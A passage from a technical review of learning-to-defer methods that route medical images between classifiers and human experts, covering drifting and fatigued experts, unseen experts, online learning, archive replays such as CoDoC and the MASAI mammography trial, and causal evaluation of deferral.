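Even a real change matters to a deferral rule only if it changes who should answer. In the CT study, the rise from 1.1% to 3.7% would change who should answer only if the classifier's error rate were between those two figures.

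### Deferral rules that depend on time

With an expert who drifts, the system should defer at step t of a working session when

P_t(m=y|x) ≥ max over k of P(y=k|x)

Mou and colleagues built two systems to approximate this rule. Both use the softmax loss, and they differ in how the deferral score changes with time.

The simpler system has one shared classifier and a separate deferral output for each position in the session, so a session of 50 images needs 50 deferral outputs. The output for position 37 learns how the expert usually performs on the 37th image, but it has no information about how the expert is performing in the current session.

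The other system computes the deferral score with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one input to the next. At each step the network receives the image's features and whether the expert's last observed answer was right. This result updates after every image in training, but only after deferred images in use.

The researchers based the drift in their main experiment on three of the 18 CIFAR-10H annotators. They smoothed each annotator's record into a curve of 50 accuracies and simulated an expert who followed it. At each point on the curve, the simulated expert was equally accurate on every image. The table gives each system's average accuracy over the session, in percent, on the CIFAR-10 test images. "Ordinary deferral" is a softmax system that ignores time.

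| Annotator and drift | Ordinary deferral | One output per position | Recurrent | Recurrent, no feedback in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454: almost perfect, then a sharp fall | 90.38 | 93.83 | 93.70 | 93.34 |
| 1004: a brief collapse, then recovery | 91.51 | 93.52 | 93.66 | 93.62 |
| 54: early improvement, later decline, partial recovery | 93.93 | 94.86 | 94.84 | 94.80 |

Both systems gained by deferring more when the expert was accurate and keeping more images when accuracy fell. The recurrent system beat ordinary deferral by 3.32, 2.15 and 0.92 points for the three annotators. Only 0.36, 0.03 and 0.05 points of that came from feedback on the expert's answers, and the rest came from the time pattern learned in training. This is expected when the simulated expert follows the same curve in training and testing, because the expert's accuracy can then be predicted from the position in the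 session.

Mou and colleagues then replaced the simulated answers with the annotators' real ones, in their original order. The recurrent system's lead over ordinary deferral was 3.8 points for annotator 454 (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0), 1.8 for annotator 1004 (0.5 to 3.3) and 0.8 for annotator 54 (−0.3 to 1.9). The remaining gains are encouraging because real answers are harder to predict than simulated ones, as they also depend on which photographs the annotator found difficult.

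However, the replay used the same 200 answers that had produced each annotator's accuracy curve, so the system had in effect trained on the timing of the lapses it then had to handle. Annotator 454 lost accuracy after about 120 photographs in this session, but might do so after 60 in another, or not at all. Testing whether the gains carry over to a new session would require at least two sessions from the same person.

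### A radiologist's week

The chest X-ray experiment used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images, and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy varied over a working week. The pattern came from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, which measured how closely each preliminary report matched the version reviewed by senior staff. The match generally worsened over the working day and partly recovered around midday. This match reflects the wording of reports, not diagnostic accuracy, so Mou and colleagues used only the shape of the curve. They set the scale using the performance of three individual radiologists, which ranged from 0.695 to 0.885.

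On that scale, the drift was too small to change the deferral decision over the week. They therefore exaggerated it, doubling the differences between days and multiplying those within each day by six. The resulting radiologist's performance ranged from chance to perfect. With this expert, the recurrent system raised the average AUROC over 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.836, and the system with one output per position reached 0.837. With a second pattern, from emergency-department residents, the recurrent system raised AUROC from 0.774 to 0.806.

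Mou and colleagues call this a stress test. The results show that both systems can follow a strongly drifting expert, but not that a hospital would benefit. If the unexaggerated curve is closer to the truth, a rule that ignores the time of day would make nearly the same decisions as one that uses it.

The experiment with hateful tweets also favors adaptation by design. The researchers wrote three accuracy curves for the simulated expert, and each crosses the classifier's accuracy of about 88% at least once. The recurrent system gained 1.35 points when the expert declined steadily, 1.33 when the expert warmed up and then tired, and 0.88 when the expert improved with practice.

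### When the expert departs from the usual pattern

The learned time pattern helps little on an unusual day. To test this, Mou and colleagues lowered the simulated CIFAR-10 expert's accuracy by 15 points for five consecutive images without retraining the systems. The table gives each system's lead over ordinary deferral on those images, in percentage points.

| Annotator | Recurrent, no drop | Recurrent, 15-point drop | One output per position, 15-point drop |
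|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 3.33 | 2.43 | 2.80 |
| 1004 | 2.15 | 0.74 | 1.38 |
| 54 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Feedback was more useful here than on a normal day, adding 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three annotators. But the recurrent system never did better than the system with one output per position, which gets no feedback. A few right-or-wrong results are weak evidence of a change. An expert whose accuracy has dropped from 90% to 75% still has a 24% chance of answering five images in a row correctly, and by then the drop is over.

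Feedback helps even less when it arrives late. When the recurrent network received results only every ten images, their contribution for annotator 454 fell from 0.36 to 0.15 points. Reversing 30% of the results at random reduced it less, to 0.27 points. Late feedback is the more likely problem in a hospital that has to wait for biopsy results.

The recurrent system was also unreliable in sessions longer than those it had trained on. Mou and colleagues extended the sessions from 50 images to 60 and kept the expert's accuracy within 10 points of its value at the fiftieth image. The recurrent system stayed at least 5.71 points ahead of ordinary deferral for annotator 454. For annotator 54, it ranged from 0.96 points ahead to 1.58 points behind, depending on the size and direction of the change in the expert's accuracy. The simpler system, which reused the last of its 50 separate outputs, stayed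 ahead in every case.

### Experts who tire because the system defers to them

In those experiments, the expert's accuracy follows the clock, whatever the system does. If people tire because of the cases they handle, each deferral makes the next one less valuable. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model this directly. Their expert's accuracy w depends on ρ, the number of cases deferred so far in the session. It rises during a warm-up until ρ reaches ρ_peak:

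w(ρ) = w_0 + (w_peak − w_0) · (ρ/ρ_peak)²

After that it declines towards a floor, w_base:

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid)))

ρ_mid is the workload at which half of the decline has happened, and k sets how sudden the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, the expert starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 5 deferred cases, and falls to about 85% after 38 and 73% after 60.

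Comparing the expert with the classifier one case at a time is no longer optimal when the expert becomes less accurate with each case she handles. Suppose the classifier's chance of being right is 0.85 on one film and 0.60 on the next, while a radiologist's accuracy is 0.95 on the first film she reads and 0.75 on the second. The usual rule defers both films, since 0.95 is more than 0.85 and 0.75 is more than 0.60, and the system gets 1.70 films right on average. If the classifier keeps the first film, the radiologist reads the second with 0.95 accuracy and the average rises to 1.80.

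The system therefore has to plan, so Zhang and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The reward is 1 for each correct answer, and a penalty grows during training while the share of deferred cases is outside a chosen range. A range of 55% to 65%, for instance, gives a coverage of about 40%.

The reported accuracy is higher than that of earlier methods at the same coverage on four image data sets. The advantage held for simulated experts whose fatigue curves were absent from training. The experts in these tests err at a rate that depends only on workload, so the tests favor a method that tracks workload. The method has no guarantee on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one.

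A practical advantage of the system is that it needs no feedback on the expert's answers after deployment. It only has to count the cases it has deferred, which a hospital can do without knowing any true diagnosis. However, the count doesn't reflect whether a radiologist arrived tired after a night on call. The model also allows no recovery within a session, whereas specificity in the mammogram study was high again by mid-afternoon.

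### Experts the system has never met

A replacement radiologist is a more abrupt change than a tired one. A system trained on one person's answers has nothing to say about somebody else's unless the two have something in common. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, assume that they do, because radiologists who might work at the same hospital have had similar training. They treat each expert as a draw from a population, and write the optimal rule with the identity of the expert on duty as an extra input:

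P(m=y | x, expert) ≥ max over k of P(y=k|x)

The best classifier is the same for every expert, so only the deferral score needs to change. Tailor and colleagues adapt the softmax and one-vs-all losses in this way and prove that both remain Bayes-consistent.

The system needs a description of the new expert. This could be a list of facts, such as years in practice and certifications. A more general option is a context set, a small number of cases with the true label and the expert's answer to each. Tailor and colleagues use meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. They treat each expert in the training data as one task.

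One of the two versions tested trains a model of a typical expert and then fine-tunes it on the context set. The other passes the context set through an encoder network, which summarizes the expert as a list of numbers for the deferral score to use, so a new expert requires no further training. An attention mechanism can give more weight to the examples most like the current case, so if a new film shows a faint shadow, the radiologist's earlier readings of faint shadows count for more.

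A few answers from a new expert can be informative if the population of experts has a simple structure. Suppose half of all radiologists are right on 95% of films of some type and the other half on 60%, while the classifier is right on 80%. The average radiologist is right on 77.5%, so a rule built for the average radiologist leaves these films to the classifier. If a new radiologist reads two of them correctly, the chance that she belongs to the stronger half is 71% and her expected accuracy is 85%, so the system should defer to her. If she gets one of the two wrong, her expected accuracy falls to 66%.

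Two readings change the decision only because the system already distinguishes two kinds of reader. Without information from a population of readers, it would take about 130 readings of such films to tell a radiologist who is right on 90% of them from one who is right on 80%, with a 5% risk of error either way.

Ramgolam and colleagues also reduced the expert data needed for training. Their encoder learns from as few as 20 answers per expert on a ten-class task, and its summary of each expert is used to fill in missing answers and to adapt deferral to whoever is on duty. Twenty answers can be enough because these simulated experts are entirely consistent, so two examples of each class fully reveal how an expert performs on it.

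### Shortcuts based on class identity

New experts may not come from the same population as the old ones. Suppose every radiologist in the training data was good at pneumonia and mediocre at fractures. A network can then do well in training by deferring whenever the film suggests pneumonia, so it may not learn to use the context set. If a new radiologist is strong on fractures and weak on pneumonia, the network sends her pneumonia films instead of fracture films, even though her context set shows where she is strong.

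*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (2026) attributes this failure to the design of earlier systems, which always feed information about a given class into the same position in the network, so the network can attach a fixed meaning to "class 3". Its own system hides which class is which. It first uses Bayesian methods to estimate the expert's skill on each class from the context set, accounting for the uncertainty that comes with few examples. For example, with a uniform prior, three correct answers out of three give an estimate of 0.8, and a class with no examples stays at 0.5.

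The deferral rule then receives numbers arranged by role instead of by class. For example, it might receive 0.6 for the classifier's confidence in its top choice and 0.8 for this expert's estimated skill on that class, but nothing that identifies the class as pneumonia. Renaming the classes can't change the decision, so the rule can't learn to send cases to the radiologist just because they are pneumonia. The developers prove this invariance, and training requires fewer expert answers than the alternatives do.

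In tests on medical images and on ImageNet-16H, the method adapted to unseen experts better than earlier methods did, including experts unlike those in the training population. ImageNet-16H has recorded human answers, which makes this stronger evidence than simulations alone would be. But because the classes are hidden from the rule, when the context set is small it can't use the fact that some diagnoses are hard for nearly every radiologist. The expert's skill profile is also the same for every film, so it can't reflect that someone reads sharp images of fractures well and blurred ones badly. The attention mechanism of Tailor and colleagues could in principle pick up such a difference.

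### Learning after deployment

Meta-learned systems adapt to a new expert but stop learning once they are in use. Online methods keep learning, and researchers judge them by regret, the extra loss a system incurs over T cases compared with a benchmark that already has the knowledge the system must acquire. Three methods from 2026 assume different kinds of feedback and use different benchmarks. In the table, K is the number of confidence levels a language model can report.

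| Method | What the system observes | Benchmark | Regret over T cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* | Whether the chosen label or expert was right | Best fixed linear rule, chosen in hindsight | Order T^(2/3), or √T under a low-noise condition |
| Saketos and colleagues | The true answer to deferred queries, after an expert has reviewed them | Best policy for a known model accuracy at each confidence level | Order K · log T when accuracies are clearly above or below the deferral threshold, otherwise roughly √(KT) |
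| Montreuil and colleagues, on correcting experts | The outcome every time, but only the chosen expert's answer | Best expert and best correction for each case | Order √T · log T |

All of these bounds grow more slowly than T, so the average extra cost per case shrinks towards zero, but at different speeds. When the number of cases rises from 10,000 to a million, the bound on the average extra cost falls by a factor of about 5 if the bound on the total is of order T^(2/3), and by a factor of 10 if it is of order √T. The bounds don't measure how good the benchmark is.

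*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* studies experts who can come and go and whose accuracy can change. For each case, the system is given the list of available experts and either chooses a label itself or asks one of them. Because it receives only the result of that choice, it sometimes picks at random to gather data on the other options.

The random choices include labels as well as experts. With two labels, three radiologists on duty and a 5% rate of random choice, 2% of films would receive a diagnosis chosen without looking at the image. A hospital could not accept this, and would have to limit the random choices to the radiologists. The experiments also give the system generous feedback, because it learns whether its own label was right even when no radiologist has seen the film.

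The guarantee offers limited protection against drift because its benchmark is a single linear rule that stays the same throughout, although the rule's inputs may include information about the time or the state of the system. A linear rule that takes the hour as an input can learn that a radiologist gets steadily worse during the day, but it can't learn from the hour alone that she gets worse before lunch and better afterwards. The system could then have almost no regret and still make many avoidable errors, because the benchmark makes them too.

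**Queues.** In the setting of Saketos and colleagues, a language model's low-confidence answers join a queue for experts who never make mistakes. Confidence can depend, for example, on how many of the model's repeated attempts gave the same answer. The system incurs a penalty for each wrong answer it accepts, each expert review, and each waiting query.

These costs determine how far the accuracy threshold for deferring falls as the queue grows. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.05, each waiting query costs 0.01 per round, and the experts finish a review in half of the rounds. For the last query of a run, deferring costs 0.06 in total if the queue is empty and 0.26 if ten queries are waiting, so the threshold falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The system should therefore defer an answer with an 80% chance of being right if the queue is empty, but accept it if ten queries are waiting.

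The queue also delays learning, since the system finds out whether the model was right only after the review. Saketos and colleagues prove that no method can have much lower regret than theirs. On medical exam questions, taking the queue into account was essential when the experts were slow, and made no difference when they finished each review before the next query arrived. However, the method assumes that experts are always right, so it learns when the model errs but not when the experts do. The length of the queue reflects how busy the experts are, but not whether they have started making mistakes.

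**Correcting the expert.** A changed or unfamiliar expert may still be useful if their errors are predictable, and Montreuil and colleagues let the system remove such errors after paying for the answer. For example, if an expert who tends to forecast temperatures 3 degrees too high says 23°C, the system corrects the forecast to 20°C.

The system must choose an expert and a formula for correcting the expert's answer before it sees that answer. The formula adjusts the answer according to how far it is from the system's own forecast. For a new expert, the system starts with an even mixture of a correction learned from all experts and one learned from that expert alone, then shifts weight towards whichever has worked better. This makes a new expert with common biases useful quickly, while letting the system rely on an individual correction for an unusual one. On four data streams, this method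 had lower loss than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

The guarantee assumes that the best correction for each expert always depends in the same way on the information available before asking. An expert who forecasts temperatures 3 degrees too high all year satisfies this. But if that expert replaces a faulty thermometer in June and the system has no record of the change, it keeps subtracting 3 degrees from forecasts that are now accurate, until enough new answers outweigh the old ones.

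## Studies using recorded decisions of doctors

A programmed expert makes whatever kinds of errors the researcher chose. Archives from hospitals and screening programmes are closer to practice, because they contain cases that doctors have already judged and whose true diagnosis later became known. To test a deferral rule on such an archive, a researcher runs an algorithm on every case and looks up the doctor's recorded decision for those the rule passes to the doctor.

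Suppose an archive holds 1,000 films, on which the doctors made 60 errors and the algorithm made 50. A rule assigns 700 films to the algorithm, which contain 15 of its 50 errors, and the other 300 to the doctors, which contain 20 of their 60. Together they make 35 errors. This method puts no patient at risk, and the researcher can test any number of rules on the same records. But the total is correct only if the doctors would have made the same 20 errors when given only those 300 films.

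### Retinopathy and the triage score

Raghu and colleagues used doctors' recorded grades of retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade the disease from 1 to 5, and a patient with grade 3 or above needs a specialist, so the study treated each photograph as a yes-or-no question of whether the patient needed one. Each test photograph had grades from many individual doctors and a consensus grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion, which the study treated as correct.

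Their triage score includes the effort that automation frees. Let f(x, k) be the expected human error on photograph x with k units of effort, and g(x) the algorithm's expected error. If doctors originally spend c units on every photograph and the algorithm takes over a share α, the doctors can spend c/(1 − α) units on each of the rest. The score is

τ(x) = f(x, c/(1 − α)) − g(x)

and the system automates the share α with the highest scores. In the replay, a unit of effort was one doctor's grade. If the algorithm handles two thirds of the photographs, three doctors instead of one can grade each remaining photograph, and the majority decides.

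Having more doctors review a case doesn't always make the decision more accurate. If three doctors are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance of reading a particular photograph correctly, the majority is right just 35% of the time. A system that assigns more doctors to hard cases therefore improves accuracy when doctors are unsure but more often right than wrong, and reduces it when the case misleads most of them.

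To estimate the two errors, the researchers trained two small networks on the image features of the diagnostic network. For human error, they split the doctors' grades of each training photograph into two halves and trained the first network to predict whether the two halves would give different verdicts. They trained the second to predict whether the algorithm would agree with the doctors. Neither network learned from a consensus grade, so "human error" here means disagreement between doctors. If every doctor misreads a photograph in the same way, the first network learns to treat it as easy.

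The error rate was about 5.5% when doctors graded every photograph, about 4% when the algorithm did, and about 3.5% with the best split between them. Doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5% of the photographs, so choosing cases well could help with only a small part of the data. Some of the half-point improvement over the algorithm probably came from the additional opinions. Ranking photographs by the algorithm's uncertainty, p(1 − p), also led to fewer errors than using doctors or the algorithm alone, but the improvement was smaller than with the two error predictors.

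The algorithm made no errors on the 35% of photographs it was most certain about, or on the top 44% as ranked by the two predictors. A hospital that considers an algorithm's mistake far worse than a doctor's could therefore still automate those photographs. However, the researchers found the cutoff by seeing where the first error occurred in the test data, and the first error might come sooner in a new batch. They repeated the test on photographs without consensus grades, using half of each photograph's grades as the truth. In one of three training runs, two errors fell in the first tenth of the photographs, which cut the error-free share from 24% to 10%.

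### How much better the predictions could be

Raghu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by the true difference between the model's error and the doctors' error, using the share of doctors who had graded each one wrongly. Splitting the work by this ranking gave much better results than using the learned predictors. The researchers concluded that better predictions of error might help more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

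The gap is the most that better predictors could gain, and no predictor could close all of it, because the benchmark uses the correct answers to choose which cases go to the doctors. Suppose 100 photographs look alike and the algorithm misreads 10 of them, but nothing in the images shows which 10. The benchmark sends exactly those 10 to the doctors, whereas any predictor that works from the image must give all 100 the same score. The experiment can't distinguish errors that a better predictor would foresee from errors that no predictor could.

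### Breast cancer and tuberculosis screening

CoDoC, the system of Dvijotham and colleagues, replaces the separate error predictors with a single question: at which scores of the diagnostic model did clinicians do better than the model? The developers choose a number λ between 0 and 1 that weights sensitivity (the share of sick people the system flags) against specificity. Below the model's threshold for recalling a woman, the model would send her home. Deferring helps if she has cancer and the clinician would notice it, and hurts if she is healthy and the clinician would recall her. The system should therefore defer a band of scores below the threshold when

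λ · (share of all cancers that are in the band and that clinicians caught) > (1 − λ) · (share of all healthy women who are in the band and whom clinicians recalled)

Above the threshold, the system similarly weighs the false alarms that clinicians would correct against the cancers they would dismiss. Suppose a band below the threshold contains 2% of all cancers and 1% of all healthy women, and clinicians would recall everyone in it. The system defers the band to clinicians with λ = 0.5 but not with λ = 0.2. Minimizing the 0-1 loss would also leave the band to the model, because among 1,000 women, 10 of them with cancer, deferral would on average catch 0.2 more cancers and cause 9.9 more false alarms.

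The British test set included 25,856 women from two screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. The tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half of whom formed the test set. Radiologists and five commercial products had each assessed whether a chest X-ray justified a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Each cell below gives sensitivity, then specificity, in percent.

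| Setting | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to one reader, tuned for sensitivity | 62.7, 92.8 | 64.9, 93.9 | 72.6, 91.8 |
| UK mammograms, deferring to one reader, tuned for specificity | 62.7, 92.8 | 64.9, 93.9 | 64.4, 96.5 |
| UK mammograms, deferring to two readers with arbitration | 67.6, 96.1 | 64.9, 93.9 | 68.3, 96.9 |
| US mammograms, deferring to one reader | 96.7, 84.5 | 86.7, 70.0 | 96.7, 90.9 |
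| Tuberculosis, third product | 89.4, 62.4 | 89.7, 62.7 | 89.2, 67.7 |
| Tuberculosis, fifth product | 89.4, 62.4 | 92.8, 69.1 | 91.8, 71.7 |

The American clinicians seem far more sensitive than the British ones partly because the American data counted only cancers confirmed within 120 days. If everyone missed a cancer and it was found a year later, the breast was recorded as healthy. The American test set also held only about 30 cancers, and clinicians caught all but one (96.7%).

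In the British programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Deferring only some mammograms to that process cut the average number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7, and the number of women recalled from 48 to 41 per 1,000, at about the same sensitivity. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, though the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

They also describe CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, for 15% of one reader's workload. Only its specificity was higher, at 96.5% against 96.1%. Its sensitivity was 64.4% against 67.6%, or about 13 more missed cancers among the 414. In their statistical tests, they count a drop of up to five points as "non-inferior", a generous margin for a screening programme.

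On tuberculosis, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the five products, compared with the product alone, but gave no clear gain for the two strongest. To find out why, the researchers fitted as many as ten deferral bands directly to the test data. This gave the system an unfair advantage, yet it barely improved on those two products. Radiologists may have been right on some of the cases these products got wrong, but no band of scores contained enough of those cases for deferral to help much. The test covers only rules based on the score, and a rule that also used the image might find more of them. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before buying a deferral system.

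One test used an American community screening centre whose cases were not in the diagnostic model's training data. The model did worse there than in Britain. CoDoC still raised sensitivity by 6.9 points over the radiologists (95% interval 0.4 to 13.2), or alternatively specificity by 3.2 points, with 55% fewer readings. However, as with the other American collection, the researchers had first fitted the deferral rule on local cases. For this centre they used 8,783 examinations, 139 of them with cancer.

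The evidence on new readers is better. CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British reader whose decisions were not used to fit the rule. On average, sensitivity rose by 5.4 points and specificity by 0.9. The rule may have transferred so well within one national programme because it relies only on how readers in general perform at each score, and so depends little on any individual.

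### Predicting disagreement instead of error

True diagnoses are hard to obtain, and some researchers do without them. In *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023) studied 9,775 patients at a Vietnamese hospital where radiologists used DrAid, a program that lists findings on chest X-rays. They compared DrAid's findings with the radiologist's final report. They give an average disagreement rate of 6.5% per finding, although the rates they list for individual findings average 5.3%.

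They propose predicting these disagreements and organizing the radiologist's screen around them. If the predictor predicts a disagreement about an urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung, the radiologist must answer yes or no before submitting the report. If it predicts agreement, the program automatically adds its positive findings to the report, and the radiologist can remove them. Unlike in a deferral system, a radiologist still handles every film.

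Sanchez and colleagues simulated a disagreement predictor with weighted coin flips instead of training one. The simulated predictor caught 80% of real disagreements and raised a false alarm on 3% of agreements. They then estimated the radiologist's workload by giving each on-screen action an effort score, which they guessed themselves. With second readings for 5% of disagreements on urgent findings, the workload fell by 4.8%. With false alarms on 10% of agreements, it rose by 12%. If 50 of 1,000 findings are real disagreements, the predictor catches 40 of them, and a 10% false-alarm rate adds 95 false alarms. Predicting a rare event, such as an error by a good doctor, is of little use unless false alarms are even rarer.

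Disagreement is also a poor substitute for error in these records. The radiologist could see DrAid's findings while writing the report, so some of the agreement may come from following the program. One radiologist labelled more than 99% of the films. When the radiologist and DrAid disagree, the data don't show which is wrong. Raghu and colleagues' disagreement labels avoid the first two problems because many doctors graded the photographs independently, but they don't show who is wrong either.

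### Newer replays

If an archive records more than two kinds of answer, a system can choose among more than two options. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had judged both with and without the help of software. Because different radiologists had read different films, they pooled them into one average expert. Over 14 conditions, this expert was right 91.9% of the time alone and 92.3% with help, and the software was right 92.0% of the time. Ordinary deferral between the software and the unaided expert reached 92.0%, no better than the software alone. When the system could also choose the aided expert, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred.

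The system reached the same 97.5% when its only input was the name of the condition. With that input, it could learn only which of the three options does best on each of 14 conditions. Raw image features lowered the same network's accuracy to 94.4% or less. Ordinary deferral beat the software and the radiologists on two larger collections, but there the researchers simulated the software's answers. Because the recorded data had so few films and a blended expert, the failure of ordinary deferral on it is weak evidence that radiologists' errors are unpredictable. The failure does fit the earlier suspicion that simulations make those errors look more predictable than they are.

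The largest recent studies of this kind concern mammography, and most of them apply a threshold to the software's output without modelling the radiologist. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues of 41,469 Dutch screening examinations. They fitted the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The software decided alone when its output was classed as certain, which happened in 38% of examinations, and two radiologists read the rest. Per 1,000 examinations, this strategy gave 23.6 recalls and detected 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for ordinary double reading. The software alone would have made 19% of the recalls. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a journal on managed care, that the numbers probably would not apply directly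 to other countries, partly because a single radiologist reads most American mammograms.

Norwegian records give an idea of what such a threshold would miss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that the 70% of examinations the software scored as least suspicious contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening (1.8%) and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers (34.5%), which were found between screening rounds. Radiologists had not detected these interval cancers either, so leaving the examinations unread would not have caused any more of them to be missed. The 3% of examinations with the highest scores contained another 344 interval cancers. The software might have caught these where two radiologists did not, though some of the tumours may have been invisible or absent at the time.

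It also isn't obvious which cases the radiologist should keep. Most of these systems automate the normal films. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* compared four arrangements in a simulation of liver cancer screening, and the best one did the reverse, with radiologists checking the images on which the software had found nothing to act on. This cut their workload by 54.5% with no meaningful loss of sensitivity, and specificity improved.

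### Which effects the records can identify

Most studies report the accuracy of the whole system, which understates how much deferral matters for the patients it affects. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) treats deferral like a medical treatment. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the human answers and one if the model does, scored 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The effect of deferring the case is the human's score minus the model's, so it is 1, 0 or −1. What a researcher can learn about this effect depends on whose answers are available.

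If the model's answers exist for every case and the human's only for the deferred ones, the researcher can calculate the effect of deferral on each deferred case, and therefore the average effect. Suppose a system defers 100 of 1,000 films, and the radiologist reads 90 of those 100 correctly, while the model would have read 70 correctly. The average effect of deferral is 20 percentage points, but system accuracy rises by only 2 points because it is measured over all 1,000 films.

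The effect of deferral is harder to estimate if each case has only the answer of whoever handled it. The researcher can then compare cases just above and just below the deferral threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. If radiologists are right on 88% of the films that barely qualified for deferral and the model is right on 80% of the films that barely missed it, deferral adds about 8 percentage points of accuracy at the threshold. The method assumes that the accuracy of both changes smoothly with the deferral score, which data can disprove but not confirm. The estimate applies only to films near the threshold, but it shows which way to move the threshold, because a positive effect means that the system should defer more.

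A hospital that introduces a model to do work that doctors used to do has no doctor's answer for the films the model reads instead. A replay of archived cases does not have this problem, because doctors judged all of them.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic data set and four real ones, and studied the most accurate method for each. On chest X-rays, the average effect of deferral on the deferred films was largest, at 20.9 points, when the model kept 80% of the films. On photographs of galaxies, deferral did harm whenever the model kept less than 70% of the cases, because the model classified them better than people did. The regression method gave few significant effects on the real data because it relies mainly on cases near the threshold and the test sets were small.

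They also found that deferral on the X-rays helped men by up to 26.2 points, while the effect for women was smaller and not significantly different from zero. They conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. The set has about 4,000 films, of which a fifth were for testing, so at 80% coverage the system deferred only about 160 films of men and women together, and an effect for women could easily go undetected.

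### When doctors see only the deferred cases

The causal framework makes explicit the central assumption of every replay, that the outcome for one case does not depend on how the system assigns the others. A radiologist who reads a deferred film correctly, for example, must have been able to do so whether the list held only 300 difficult films or the same 300 mixed with 700 easy ones. Fatigue and a changed mix of cases both violate this assumption, and *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports more false negatives from clinicians who worked with a tool that abstained on some patients. Palomba and colleagues leave to future work how deferral influences human behaviour, and Dvijotham and colleagues say that measuring real gains would require prospective studies with readers.

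The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much doctors' error rates could rise before the reported gains disappeared. The retinopathy split was half a percentage point better than full automation. If doctors handled 30% of the photographs, an increase of only 1.7 points in their error rate on those would erase the advantage. CoDoC's specificity was 0.8 points higher than that of double reading, and it deferred roughly a third of the women. The gain would disappear if readers recalled about 2.4 more of every 100 healthy women deferred to them. Shifts of that size are well within readers' hour-to-hour variation. The workload savings are less sensitive to such shifts, because they depend mostly on how many cases the system handles itself.

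Deferred cases can be harder without including more disease. In the Dutch replay, the cancer rate was 8.6 per 1,000 among the examinations left to radiologists and 9.8 among those the software decided, so radiologists would have seen cancer about as often as before. But the software's AUROC was 0.87 on the deferred examinations and 0.96 on the others, so radiologists would no longer have read many of the clear cases, both normal and abnormal.

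A randomized trial avoids the assumption because its radiologists actually work under the new arrangement. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on one such trial, the Swedish MASAI trial, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. It assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary double reading or to screening where software chose whether one or two radiologists read each examination. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

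MASAI is much stronger evidence that software can allocate radiologists' attention safely than any replay of recorded decisions. However, it did not test full deferral, because at least one radiologist read every examination. The software also marked suspicious areas for the readers. The higher sensitivity may therefore come from these marks, from the allocation of second readings, or from readers taking more care with examinations they knew the software had rated high risk.

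## Studies in which people judge the deferred cases

Researchers who replay recorded decisions assume that experts would be just as accurate if they saw only the deferred cases and knew that a machine had chosen them. Several experiments have tested this by having people judge deferred cases. Most used online volunteers and short tasks. This lets researchers isolate one cause at a time, which a trial like MASAI can't do, but it makes the results harder to apply to hospitals.

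### Deferral changes the mix of cases

Pesenti and colleagues began by checking what deferral systems send to people. They trained systems on galaxy photographs, tweets, CIFAR-10H and chest X-rays, using a realizable-consistent loss, a confidence threshold and confidence comparison. With all three methods, imbalanced training data led the system to defer a disproportionate share of the rare class. In the X-ray training data, 3.21% of cases were positive. At 90% coverage, a system that deferred at random would pass on 10% of the positive X-rays, but these systems passed on 38% to 48%.

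A likely reason is that a classifier trained on few positive examples is seldom sure about a positive film. It might give most healthy films a 1% probability of disease and most diseased ones 40%, so the films it is unsure about are largely the diseased ones. Deferring them is sensible, but it changes the mix of films the radiologist sees. If the test films had the same share of positives as the training films, 12% to 15% of the deferred films would be positive, about four to five times the usual share. With a milder imbalance, positives can even become the majority of deferred films. If 20% of all films were positive and the system deferred 10% of all films, including 45% of the positives, then 90% of the radiologist's list would be positive.

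### Lower accuracy on the common class

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether a lopsided list affects the people who judge it. They recruited 300 volunteers online and kept the 226 who had left the browser tab at most once. Each volunteer classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. The instructions explained that an AI model had found it safer or better to involve a human on these images. Volunteers saw six examples of each class and received no feedback.

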